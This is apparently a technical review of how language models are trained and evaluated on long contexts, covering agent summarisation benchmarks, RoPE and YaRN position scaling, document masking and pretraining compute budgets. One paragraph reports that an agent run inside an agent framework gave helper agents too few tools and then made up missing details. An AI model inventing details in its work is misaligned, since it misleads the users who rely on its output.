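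Accuracy changed little. Across all benchmarks and limits, Opus scored from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full record, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 3.3 lower to 4.4 higher. The exception was the Wikipedia questions, where both models lost at least a point at every limit. This fits the pattern in *CompAct-Bench*, because the findings in such a task are in the record rather than in files.

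Most of the full records were short. On SWE-bench Verified, their median length was 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most attempts never reached the 48,000-token limit that triggered a summary. In a stricter test, both models had to summarise after every action, and the median attempt never had more than 9,000 tokens in context.

| Model and benchmark | Full record | Summary after every action |
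|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% |

This is strong evidence that these two models can do standard coding tasks without a long record. The contrast with Mittal's compressed version probably depends on what the shortened context keeps and how strong the models are. Belcak and colleagues found that a faithful summary of everything that happened works poorly, and that the best summaries were briefs for the remaining work. These contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, what the agent was doing and planned to do next, and whatever it needed to finish, including a list of conditions for calling the task complete.

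Weaker models' scores fell more. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, all five open models tested scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than they did with a full record. Qwen 3.6 27B lost 3.6 points and Step 3.7 Flash lost 13.4, while Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. It wrote so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

They also replaced long inputs with files that the agent could search. On RULER's tasks at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.5% of the required answers when it got the whole text at once and 96.4% when it could search. On LongBench v2, the gain was only 1.8 points. Search suits RULER because the answers are often distinctive strings. It also lets the model use tools and take many steps instead of answering once, so the comparison shows more about which method works better than about how well the model reads long text.

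The paper estimates that short contexts make the six multi-step benchmarks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper to run, assuming that providers would charge less for short contexts. At published prices, limiting the context to 24,000 tokens cut the cost of repairing the SWE-bench bugs from $420 to $296 for Opus but raised it from $168 to $189 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more and reused less of its cache.

### From test agents to deployed ones

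Developers have published little about how their own agents behave as the context grows. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens, although the window had room for over a million. Google calls the observation anecdotal and doesn't say how often the repetition occurred. A model that learned to continue text might well treat hundreds of its own past actions as a pattern to continue, but the repetition may also be partly due to the game, which has many similar situations.

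The software around a model can affect a product's results as much as the model does. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Anthropic's agent framework, its success rate dropped from 34.0% to 26.7%. The model started helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, and later made up some of the missing details. With Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling, the same model reached 49.3% on the same tasks. A bare model's score is therefore a poor guide to how a product built on it will perform.

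Most of the tests also leave out the user. Belcak and colleagues note that people who work alongside coding agents commonly see important details disappear after a summary, including preferences they stated earlier. While an agent working alone needs only what its task requires, one working with a person also has to keep whatever might matter for the next request, which it can't predict. One of their six benchmarks has a simulated customer, and short contexts didn't hurt performance there, but its conversations are short and follow scripted goals.

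For the agents tested, there is good evidence that success falls as tasks require more dependent steps or more reading, and that two strong models can complete standard coding tasks with short contexts. The finding that search agents give up early is solid for the four open models tested and unproven for closed ones. None of these studies shows how often deployed agents stop too soon, lose an instruction in a summary or start repeating themselves. Measuring that would require logs of real sessions that record the context length at each step, every summary, and whether the user then had to repeat or correct something. Even such logs would not show whether length itself causes failures, because long sessions tend to be the hard ones. To find that out, a developer would have to randomly vary the context length at which the agent summarises and compare the results across sessions.

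## How a model trained on short sequences is extended to long ones

Developers do most of a model's pretraining on short sequences because attention takes more computation on long ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives this reason for pretraining Llama 3 mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. A coding agent's record can grow to 100,000 tokens, far beyond that length. To extend the model, developers adjust how it encodes position late in pretraining and lengthen the sequences in steps. They then have to keep post-training from undoing this extension.

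### How RoPE encodes distance

RoPE treats every query and key as a set of arrows. It takes the entries of the vector two at a time and reads each pair as the coordinates of an arrow on a flat surface, so a vector of 128 entries gives 64 arrows. For a token at position *i*, RoPE turns arrow number *p* by the angle *iθ<sub>p</sub>*, where

$$\theta_p = B^{-2p/d_k}, \qquad p = 0, 1, \ldots, d_k/2 - 1$$

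Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in a key, as before, and *B* is the base, a constant the developer chooses. Arrow 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token whatever the base. Each later arrow turns more slowly than the one before, like the second, minute and hour hands of a clock.

Suppose arrow *p* of a query starts at angle *a<sub>p</sub>*, and the same arrow of a key starts at *c<sub>p</sub>*. If the query is at position *i* and the key at position *j*, RoPE turns them to *a<sub>p</sub>* + *iθ<sub>p</sub>* and *c<sub>p</sub>* + *jθ<sub>p</sub>*. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up all the arrows gives the score:

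$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{p} |q_{i,p}|\,|k_{j,p}|\,\cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_p + a_p - c_p\big)$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference, *i* − *j*. A query at position 10 and a key at position 7 get the same score as they would at positions 1,010 and 1,007. The score also depends on the content of the two tokens, which sets the lengths of the arrows and their starting angles.

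### What the base does

In a 128-entry head, the slowest arrow returns to its starting angle after 2π × *B*<sup>126/128</sup> positions, where *B* is the base. That is about 54,000 positions for a base of 10,000, which most early RoPE models used, and about 2.6 million for Llama 3's base of 500,000. Past 54,000 tokens, the slowest arrow at the lower base repeats earlier angles, just as an hour hand points the same way at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. Only the exact combination of the faster arrows then distinguishes a short distance from a very long one.

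A high base prevents the repetition, but long sequences still produce angles that did not occur in training. At base 500,000, 35 of the 64 arrows make at least one full turn within 8,192 tokens, so training at that length covers all their angles. The other 29 make only part of a turn, and the slowest moves about one degree. At 131,072 tokens it reaches 18 degrees, sixteen times as far as it turns in the short sequences. This is probably why Meta still needed a long-context stage even though it chose a high base from the start. The evidence it cites for that base covers only lengths up to 32,768 tokens, a quarter of Llama 3's final window.

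### Slowing the rotations

Developers have three common ways to change the rotations of a model that has already learned from short sequences.

Position interpolation divides every position by the extension factor. To go from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens the factor is 16, so position 131,072 gets the angles that position 8,192 used to have, and no arrow turns further than it did in training. The method loses precision at short range, because the fastest arrow now turns less than four degrees between one word and the next, down from 57. A model that learned word order from the larger steps can make mistakes about neighbouring words until further training corrects them.

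Raising the base doesn't change the speed of the fastest arrow, but it slows the others, by a larger factor the slower they already were. Raising it from 10,000 to 500,000 makes the slowest arrow turn 47 times more slowly. If a developer does this after pretraining, nearly every arrow moves at an unfamiliar speed, and the model has to relearn distances that it already handled well.

YaRN ("yet another RoPE extension") slows each arrow, meaning each pair of entries that RoPE rotates with position, by an amount that depends on how far it turned in training. With the usual settings, arrows that made more than 32 full turns within the trained length keep their speed. Those that made less than one full turn slow by the full extension factor, as in position interpolation, and those in between slow by an intermediate amount. In a 128-entry head with base 500,000 and a trained length of 8,192, 19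 arrows keep their speed, 16 slow partially and 29 slow by the full factor. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores, by about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension, because the attention weights would otherwise spread over many more tokens.

The table compares how many tokens an arrow takes to make a full turn under each of the three methods. The head has 128 entries, the original base is 10,000 and the trained length is 8,192 tokens.

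| Method | Fastest arrow | Middle arrow | Slowest arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.3 | 628 | 54,000 |
| Position interpolation, factor 16 | 101 | 10,053 | 871,000 |
| Base raised to 500,000 | 6.3 | 4,443 | 2,559,000 |
| YaRN, factor 16 | 6.3 | between 628 and 10,053 | 871,000 |

YaRN adds no parameters, so anyone can switch it on when the model runs, with no further training. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, found that this does little for reasoning over long texts. With Qwen2.5-7B, which supports 32,000 tokens without YaRN, it raised the score on MRCR from 5.6 to 11.4 for inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. But it lowered the score from 46.5 to 31.9 for inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which the model could already accept. On LongBench v2 the difference was less than a point. (Their third test says little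 about YaRN, because the untrained model got only about 20% right even on the shortest texts.)

YaRN helped much more after a little training. Once trained on 60 conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the same model scored 44.1 on the longest MRCR inputs with YaRN and 31.7 without it. Mehta and colleagues then assigned the tokens of each short training text increasing positions drawn from a much larger range, and widened the range as training went on. This raised the score to 68.8. The method trains the model on large rotations without needing long sequences. It doesn't train the model to pick one passage out of 100,000 tokens of competing text, though, so it is unlikely to replace long sequences altogether.

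Some models need the change in only part of the network. In Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, three of every four layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole context. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) applies YaRN to the full-attention layers alone, since the others never handle distances above 1,024 tokens, however long the input is. At 64,000 tokens, this layer-selective YaRN scored 0.64 on RULER, against 0.52 for a raised base in every layer and 0.33 for unchanged rotations. The reasoning is sound, but the comparison varies both the method and the choice of layers, so the effect of the selection can't be separated out without a run that used YaRN in every layer. A formatting error in some of the prompts also lowered all three scores.

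The rotation settings are easy to lose because they are stored in a configuration file, not among the model's parameters. During work on Apertus 1.5, a conversion tool silently dropped them, and the converted models scored worse than the originals. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concluded in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the conversion caused part of an apparent decline in quality.

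### Lengthening the sequences

After the rotations are adjusted, the model trains on longer sequences. Meta increased the sequence length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. It ended each stage only when the model's scores on short inputs had fully recovered and the model solved needle tests perfectly up to the new length. The first condition implies that short-input scores dropped each time the sequences got longer. The second is a weak test of long-context ability, as the RULER results showed.

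Other developers take bigger steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training that began at 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and then 1 million. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues raised the base from 500,000 to 4 million during the extension, and a separate scaling factor from 8 to 32. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at the low value from the end of the previous stage, to limit how much the rest of the model changed while it adapted to longer sequences.

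### Splitting a sequence across chips

A long training sequence may not fit into the memory of the chips that would normally process it. For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta used context parallelism, which divides the sequence among groups of chips.

Meta cut each sequence of 131,072 tokens into 32 chunks of 4,096 and assigned two chunks to each of 16 groups. A token late in the sequence attends to far more earlier tokens than one near the start, so if every group took two neighbouring chunks, the last group would compute about 31 times as many attention scores as the first. Meta therefore paired the first chunk with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, so that every group computes the same number of scores.

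Each group computes the queries for its own chunks, but those queries may need keys and values from anywhere earlier in the sequence. The groups therefore send each other all their keys and values before each computes its share of the attention. The data they send grows in proportion to the sequence length, while the computation grows with its square, so sending takes up little of the time when sequences are very long. Meta kept the batch at about 16.8 million tokens by cutting it from 2,048 short sequences to 128 long ones. The chips reached 38% of their theoretical peak speed, compared with 41% on the same number of chips before the extension.

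### Keeping documents apart

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* reports that the median document in one web corpus has 244 tokens. More than 500 documents of that size fit into a sequence of 131,072 tokens. Without a further restriction on attention, a model predicting the next word of a recipe could attend to the football report packed in front of it.

Document masking gives an attention weight of zero to every token outside the current document, in the same way that the ordinary mask hides later tokens. Meta found that it made little difference in standard pretraining but was important on very long sequences. Meta's report gives no reason, but a plausible one is that, without the mask, a long sequence lets tokens attend to hundreds of unrelated texts, which would teach the model that distant text is mostly useless.

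The mask also saves computation when the software skips the scores that the mask would set to zero. Training Apertus 1.5 at 131,072 tokens took about as much computation as training its predecessor at 65,536, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the mask.

But the mask keeps tokens from attending to other documents, so a long sequence of short documents doesn't train the model to attend over long distances. If a sequence of 131,072 tokens consists of 244-token documents, no token attends to another more than 243 positions away. A stated trained length of 128,000 tokens therefore overstates the distances over which the model learned to attend, unless many of the documents are long too.

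### Attention that reads less

Context parallelism spreads the work of processing long sequences over more chips without reducing it. DeepSeek-V4 also reduces the work by alternating two kinds of attention layer, neither of which compares each token with every earlier one.

Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using learned weights. A small selector then scores the merged entries, and each token attends only to the highest-scoring ones, 1,024 of them in the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most.

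At position 1,048,576, ordinary attention would compare a token with more than a million keys. A compressed sparse layer reduces these to 262,144 entries and attends to 1,024 of them, while a heavily compressed layer attends to 8,192. The selector still processes all 262,144 entries, but it uses short vectors and very low numerical precision, so this takes little compute. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed.

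Merging 128 tokens into one entry must lose detail, so the heavily compressed layers probably carry the general meaning of distant text while the sparse layers recover exact wording. If the selector misses an entry, the sparse layer can't use the passage that entry represents. DeepSeek began training with ordinary attention and introduced selection only once sequences reached 64,000 tokens, after a short stage that prepared the selector.

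Compression also complicates context parallelism, because tokens that belong in one entry may be split between two groups of chips. Each group of chips therefore passes its last few uncompressed keys and values to the next group before compression.

DeepSeek-V4 also adds a learned number to the sum in the denominator of the attention softmax, so the weights on real tokens no longer have to add up to 100%. When nothing in a long text is relevant to a head, the head can therefore give almost no weight to any of it.

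The pretrained V4-Pro scores 51.5% on LongBench v2 and the smaller pretrained V4-Flash scores 44.7%, compared with 40.2% for their predecessor. V4-Flash uses about a third as many parameters per token as the predecessor, so size doesn't explain its gain. The V4 training data also included more long documents, so it isn't clear from the scores whether the data or the new attention caused the improvement.

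### Where long text comes from

Because document masking cuts a sequence back to its individual documents, a long-context stage needs documents that are long themselves. Books are the obvious source. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* gives a median of 77,297 tokens for a books corpus, more than 300 times the figure for web documents. Yet books have almost vanished from the open training collections that it surveys:

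| Collection | Year | Share of books |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | about 15% |
| Training mixture of the first LLaMA | 2023 | 4.5% |
| Dolma | 2024 | 0.2% |

Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, has no books source. Different teams built these collections, and companies with closed models rarely say what data they use, so the trend may not hold for the largest developers. A book also loses most of its value as long text when a developer splits it. *Moby-Dick*, at about 283,000 tokens, becomes 35 fragments at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens.

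PDFs now supply some of the long training documents that used to come from books. Developers use models that read images to convert scanned and formatted PDFs into text, including reports, papers and manuals that older web collections mostly lacked. DeepSeek favoured scientific papers and technical reports when it collected long documents for V4. Xu and colleagues drew most of the tokens for Apertus 1.5's long-context stage from a text mixture that was about 7% converted PDFs.

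Code repositories are another source, since the files of one project depend on each other. For Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues joined related files from a repository, put them in front of a file with a missing section and trained the model to fill the gap. The missing section might depend on a function defined several files earlier, about as far away as it would be in a real project. They also used records of agents at work, which are naturally long, but had to cut back on long reasoning texts, because these made up so much of the longest material that they pushed the model towards that style.

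A large dataset can still have too few documents of a particular length. The image part of Apertus 1.5's training data had enough long documents for the final step of 262,144 tokens, but too few in the length range needed for the shorter steps. At the 131,072-token step, only about a third of the image data came from long documents, and short documents made up the rest.

### Tasks that force a model to look back

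Xu and colleagues added synthetic tasks that a model can solve only by using distant text. They took real documents and inserted questions whose answers a program can check. The tasks included reordering shuffled sections, common-word extraction (counting how often certain words occur in the document), and artificial needles (retrieving a planted fact from among invented listings that resemble it).

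Shorter documents with more questions, up to ten per document for word counting, made the tasks harder, and longer documents with fewer questions made them easier. The wording of the questions and answers also varied so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed phrasing. In the shuffled documents and invented listings, parts of the input were masked to avoid teaching the model that such text is normal.

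These tasks made up about a quarter of the material that the team added for the long-context stage, but the training algorithm scores only the answers, which take about six tokens for a word count and 14 for a section order. Xu and colleagues estimate that the scored share falls from about 0.3% of the synthetic tokens at a length of 32,768 to 0.05% at 262,144. Each example therefore takes a great deal of computation, though the model learns from only a few dozen of its tokens.

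The word-counting and needle tasks also closely resemble parts of RULER, which the same team uses to measure long-context ability, so some of the model's gains on RULER may come from training on similar tasks.

### Post-training on long inputs

A model can lose much of its long-context ability when developers turn it into an assistant. Xu and colleagues trained the smaller Apertus 1.5 model on example conversations in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Its RULER score at 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short inputs did not fall. Citing other researchers' work, they attribute the drop to short examples pushing the model's attention towards nearby text.

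They fixed this with a second round of training on example conversations at the full 262,144 tokens. Long text made up only 1% of the tokens, and long image and audio material about 30%. The rest was short, to protect the model's existing skills. They then tested several saved versions of the model across input lengths and kept the best one.

Meta saw a similar loss when it trained Llama 3 on short examples alone. The best mixture in its tests contained 0.1% long examples. These averaged about 38,000 tokens, compared with 846 across all examples, so they made up roughly 5% of the tokens.

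People find it tedious to read a long document and write good questions about it, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 generate most of the long examples. Those versions could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and Meta worked around the limit in three ways:

- For questions, it split a long document into chunks, had the model write a question and answer about one chunk, and then trained on the question with the whole document as context.
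- For summaries, it had the model summarise each chunk and then summarise the summaries. It also used these to write questions that require an understanding of the whole document.
- For code, it removed a file that at least five other files in a project depended on. The model then had to identify the files that relied on it and write the missing code.

Answering a question written from one chunk usually requires only that chunk, so such examples mainly teach a model to find the right passage. The summaries and code tasks come closer to requiring the whole text.

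Mellum 2's developers avoided short sequences at this stage by packing their example conversations into sequences of 131,072 tokens. They dropped any conversation that didn't fit instead of cutting it off. Many of the conversations were presumably short, so packing alone wouldn't give the model distant evidence to use, whereas Meta's long examples did.

Later training stages seem to do less damage to long-context ability. Meta used only short examples when it trained Llama 3 on people's preferences between answers, and found that this did not hurt its long-context scores as long as the model was already good at long inputs. Meta suspects this is because the stage has fewer updates. Apertus 1.5 also needed no long documents in its later stages.

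## How much of pretraining goes to long sequences

Most developers that publish a full training schedule put between 1% and 9% of pretraining tokens into the long-context stage. The share is about 5% for Llama 3 405B, the best-documented of the large models. DeepSeek-V4 is the big exception and seems to have trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens or more for nearly its whole run. All of these shares overstate how much long text the models trained on, because a long sequence often consists of many short documents.

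### Llama 3 405B's schedule

Meta started with sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of 4 million tokens. It soon doubled both, and after 2.87 trillion tokens it doubled the batch again, to 16 million. The sequence length stayed at 8,192 until the long-context stage.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says it raised the sequence length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens after 252 million tokens of training. That would be only about 60 updates, and the learning rate took 8,000 updates to reach its peak, so Meta probably meant 252 billion. Even then, sequences of 4,096 tokens would make up less than 2% of the run.

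The long-context stage used about 800 billion tokens and raised the sequence length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps. Meta doesn't give the intermediate lengths or the number of training tokens used at each. Meta moved to the next length once the model's scores on short inputs had recovered and the model had a perfect score on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Harder tests might have required more training tokens.

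Meta's results show that a needle test can do little to distinguish between models. The finished 8B, 70B and 405B models scored 98.8, 97.5 and 98.1 on a test with several needles. On InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions about long English texts, they scored 65.1, 78.2 and 83.4. If Meta had used a test like InfiniteBench's to decide when to lengthen the training sequences, the smaller models might have stayed at each length much longer, or never moved on to the next.

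Pretraining ended with a short phase at 128,000 tokens, in which Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and used more high-quality text. Meta reports that this phase lasted 40 million tokens, which is two or three updates. "Million" is probably another mistake for "billion", because Meta used 40 billion tokens when it tested the same technique on a smaller model. With either figure, the phase adds at most about a quarter of a percentage point to the share of long sequences.

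Meta doesn't make clear whether the 800 billion tokens are part of the 15.6 trillion it gives as the model's total. In its overview, Meta describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with an 8,000-token window, followed by a stage that extends the window, which makes the 800 billion additional. In the detailed recipe, it calls long-context training one of the final stages of pretraining, which suggests that the total includes them. The 800 billion tokens are 5.1% of all pretraining tokens if the total includes them and 4.9% if it doesn't.

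### From tokens to compute

Tokens in long sequences take more computation, so the share of compute is larger than 5%. A rough formula for the number of arithmetic operations needed to train on one token in a sequence of *n* tokens is

$$C(n) = 6P + 12\,L\,d \cdot \frac{n}{2}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers and *d* the width, meaning the number of entries in the vector that represents each token.

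The first term covers the work that doesn't depend on sequence length. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter.

The second term covers the pairs of tokens in attention. In each layer, scoring one pair takes a multiplication and an addition for each of the *d* entries, counted across all heads. Adding the weighted value takes another 2*d* operations, for a total of 4*d* per pair. Training triples this to 12*d*. A token can attend only to earlier ones, so on average it scores *n*/2 tokens.

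Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The table gives the result in trillions of operations per token.

| | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Attention pairs | 0.10 | 1.62 |
| Total | 2.53 | 4.05 |

A token in a sequence of 131,072 tokens therefore costs about 1.6 times as many operations as one in a sequence of 8,192. If all 800 billion tokens had been in full-length sequences, they would have taken 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The other 14.8 trillion took 37.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the long-context stage took at most about 8% of the total. The true share is lower because five of the six steps used shorter sequences and the document mask removes pairs. If Meta had split the tokens evenly among lengths of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000, the share would be about 6%.

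The formula counts only the pairs that the mask allows. If the chips also computed scores for later tokens and then discarded them, a token in a full-length sequence would take 2.2 times as much computation as one in an 8,192-token sequence, and the share would rise to about 10%. But Meta paired early chunks of each sequence with late ones to balance the work among its chips, which would help only if the software skipped most of the masked pairs.

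Meta estimates that the whole of pretraining took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That equals 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, so Meta seems to have left out the attention pairs. The estimate also covers only 15.6 trillion tokens, which is some evidence that the 800 billion tokens are part of that total.

The long-context stage would have taken roughly one week of a ten- or eleven-week pretraining run if Meta used 16,384 chips throughout, ran them at the speeds it reports, and had no interruptions.

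### Why the quadratic term stays small

Meta delayed training on long sequences because of the compute that attention requires. A sequence 16 times longer has about 256 times as many token pairs, but the compute per token rises by only 60%.

The long-context stage has a fixed number of tokens, so the work on token pairs grows only with the number of pairs per token, which rises 16 times. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, pairs account for only 4% of the work. Sixteen times 4% is 64%, and adding the other 96%, which doesn't change, brings the total to 160% of the original work.

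Attention's computation over pairs of tokens takes a larger share of the total as sequences get longer. For Llama 3 405B, it would equal all other computation in sequences of about 196,000 tokens. In sequences of a million tokens, each token would take about six times as much computation as in sequences of 8,192, and 800 billion such tokens would take about a quarter of the training compute.

Pairs of tokens also take a larger share of the compute in smaller models, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width while the compute per pair grows only in proportion to it. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so by the same formula a token at full length takes 2.8 times as much compute as one at 8,192. If that model also had 5% of its training tokens in sequences of 131,072, they would take about 13% of its compute. Meta doesn't give the share of the 8B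 model's training tokens that were in long sequences.

Training Llama 3 405B at 131,072 tokens from the start would have taken about 60% more compute, or more than a month of extra time on the same chips. That is a strong reason for a developer to wait before training on long sequences, even though the long-context stage itself takes little compute.

### Budgets in other reports

Four other reports give enough detail to calculate the share of pretraining that goes to long sequences. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose parameters, data mixtures and training code were all released. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy, released with the same materials. The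 fourth is the Apertus 1.5 report by Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Before the long-context stage | Long-context stage | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 14.8 or 15.6 trillion, nearly all at 8K | 800 billion, rising from 8K to 128K | 5% |
| ZAYA1-8B | 12 trillion at 4K | 1.2 trillion at 32K | 9% |
| Instella-MoE | 7.2 trillion at 4K | 214 billion at 64K | 3% |
| ZGCM-1 | 4.4 trillion at 16K | 240 billion at 64K, then 181 billion at 256K | 9% |
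| Apertus 1.5 8B | about 19 trillion | 200 to 250 billion, rising from 32K to 262K | 1% |

DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model, reportedly had an even smaller share, with about 126 billion tokens at longer lengths after 14.8 trillion at 4,000.

The shares are only roughly comparable because the developers started their long-context stages at different lengths. ZGCM-1 started at 16,000 tokens, twice Llama 3's usual length. Apertus 1.5 continued from an earlier model that already had a 65,536-token window, so its 1% excludes any long-sequence training that model had. ZAYA1-8B's developers also trained on 660 billion tokens of example conversations in sequences of 131,000 tokens. This was part of post-training, but it is larger than the long-context stages of Instella-MoE, ZGCM-1 and Apertus 1.5, and counting it would raise the model's share of long sequences to 13%. Washbourne and colleagues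 believe that this much training at longer lengths significantly improves the model's long-context abilities, and they say it was feasible for them only because they used a more efficient form of attention.

Even a small long-context stage can damage other skills. In the first part of Instella-MoE's two-part stage, the model trained on about 194 billion tokens of long documents mixed with general text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8, and its score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 59.9 to 55.0.

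In the second part, the developers trained on another 20 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code, still in sequences of 65,536 tokens. The two scores rose to 81.5 and 65.7, higher than before the stage began. But the model's average on RULER fell from 83.9 to 79.4, and its average on HELMET from 43.7 to 41.5. Liu and colleagues tried four mixtures for this part and chose the one with the best recovery in mathematics and code, despite the loss on long inputs.

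This trade-off may limit long-context training as much as compute does. Meta's requirement that short-input scores recover before each new length supports this, since part of the 800 billion tokens went into restoring skills the model already had. None of these reports includes the controlled comparisons needed to show whether fewer tokens would have been enough.

### DeepSeek-V4's schedule

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro, the larger model, on 33 trillion. Both started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million. *DeepSeek-V4* does not report how many tokens were used at each length.

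DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, then introduced sparse attention at a sequence length of 64,000 tokens and kept it for the rest of training. DeepSeek's description suggests that the switch came right after the first trillion tokens. If so, only about 3% of V4-Flash's training tokens were in shorter sequences, and the other 31 trillion or so were in sequences of 64,000 or 1 million tokens. V4-Pro trained with ordinary attention for longer, but DeepSeek doesn't say how long.

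The split of those 31 trillion tokens between the two lengths is unknown. The million-token stage could have been a short final stage or a large part of the run. V4-Flash's largest batch was 75.5 million tokens, so a batch of that size made up entirely of million-token sequences would have contained 72 of them.

DeepSeek could do this because its attention layers compare each token with far fewer others. In a sequence of 65,536 tokens, each token in V4-Flash attends to at most 640 entries per layer (512 compressed entries and the latest 128 tokens). With ordinary attention, the average would be about 32,768. Choosing the entries takes some extra computation, but Meta's reason for putting off long sequences largely no longer applies.

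*The Announcement Carries the Cue* describes 8,192 tokens as the window that most pretraining still uses. Llama 3 fits that description, but ZGCM-1 doesn't, because it never trained on sequences that short, and neither does V4-Flash if this reading of its schedule is right. Pretraining sequences are getting longer, at least in some recent models, but it is much less certain that the documents inside them are getting longer too.

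### Sequence length and document length

Because of the document mask, a 64,000-token sequence packed with short web pages trains the model on the same distances between tokens as short sequences would. DeepSeek used such a mask for V4, and Instella-MoE's developers also restarted the position count at every document boundary.

ZGCM-1 is the best case for measuring the difference because the team published the lengths of individual samples at each stage. A sample is usually one document, but it may also be an agent's record or a combination of related texts. The table shows what share of the 4.79 trillion training tokens counts as long under different definitions of "long".

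| What counts as long | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In sequences longer than 16K | 421 billion | 8.8% |
| In samples longer than 16K | 112 billion | 2.3% |
| In samples longer than 64K | 31 billion | 0.6% |

During the final stage, which used sequences of 256,000 tokens, 71% of the tokens were in samples of 16,000 tokens or fewer. The team kept these short samples to preserve the model's ability on ordinary inputs.

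Even the last row overstates the amount of long-range training, because tokens early in a long sample don't have 65,536 tokens of text before them. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, only the final third can attend to anything more than 65,536 tokens back. In a sample that fills the whole 256,000, three-quarters of the tokens can. So at most 23 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of ZGCM-1's pretraining, could have taught it to use evidence from more than 65,536 tokens away.

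Similarly, the long English and multilingual texts in the four extension steps of Apertus 1.5's 8B model total about 39 billion tokens, around 0.2% of its pretraining. The image and audio material also included long documents, and the synthetic exercises required the model to use distant text, so it received more long-range training than this figure includes.

In the 32,000-token long-context stage of ZAYA1-8B's training, Washbourne and colleagues used a mixture that was 86.1% reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by other models. Only 0.8% of the mixture, about 10 billion tokens, came from data that was long to begin with.

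The reasoning traces often exceed 10,000 tokens, and some run past 30,000. To fit them into the 4,000-token sequences used earlier in pretraining, the researchers cut off the end of the reasoning but kept the final answer. With 32,000-token sequences, they could keep much more of the reasoning. A 20,000-token trace is a real long document because its parts depend on each other. But a solution may rely mostly on its most recent steps, so it probably gives the model less practice in finding distant evidence than a contract or novel of the same length would.

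Long documents are especially scarce in web text. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* takes samples of about 8 million tokens from several open collections and counts the complete 8,192-token stretches that fit inside single documents. Those stretches made up about 2% of the sample from C4, 6% from FineWeb and 14% from DCLM, which are all collections of web pages, and nearly all of a sample of books. The samples are small and the three web figures differ a lot, but most web text comes in documents too short to fill even Llama 3's ordinary sequences.

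Instella-MoE's developers seem to have run into this shortage. The first part of their context extension used about 194 billion tokens from a mixture called Longmino 100B. If the mixture contains 100 billion tokens, as its name suggests, the model went through the same material almost twice.

Longer sequences can still help when documents are short, because they split fewer of them. At 65,536 tokens, *Moby-Dick* would fall into five pieces instead of 35. DeepSeek packed documents into its sequences to minimize these cuts. Washbourne and colleagues did the same for ZAYA1-8B's example conversations, after noticing that models trained on the leftover ends of cut-off examples tended to make things up. Part of the benefit of long sequences may therefore be that the model sees whole documents, even ones only a few thousand tokens long.

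### What developers don't disclose

Meta doesn't say what kind of text it used in Llama 3's long-context stage or how long the documents were, so the 5% share can't be broken down as ZGCM-1's can. DeepSeek says it put special emphasis on collecting long documents for V4, but it doesn't give their share of the 32 trillion tokens.

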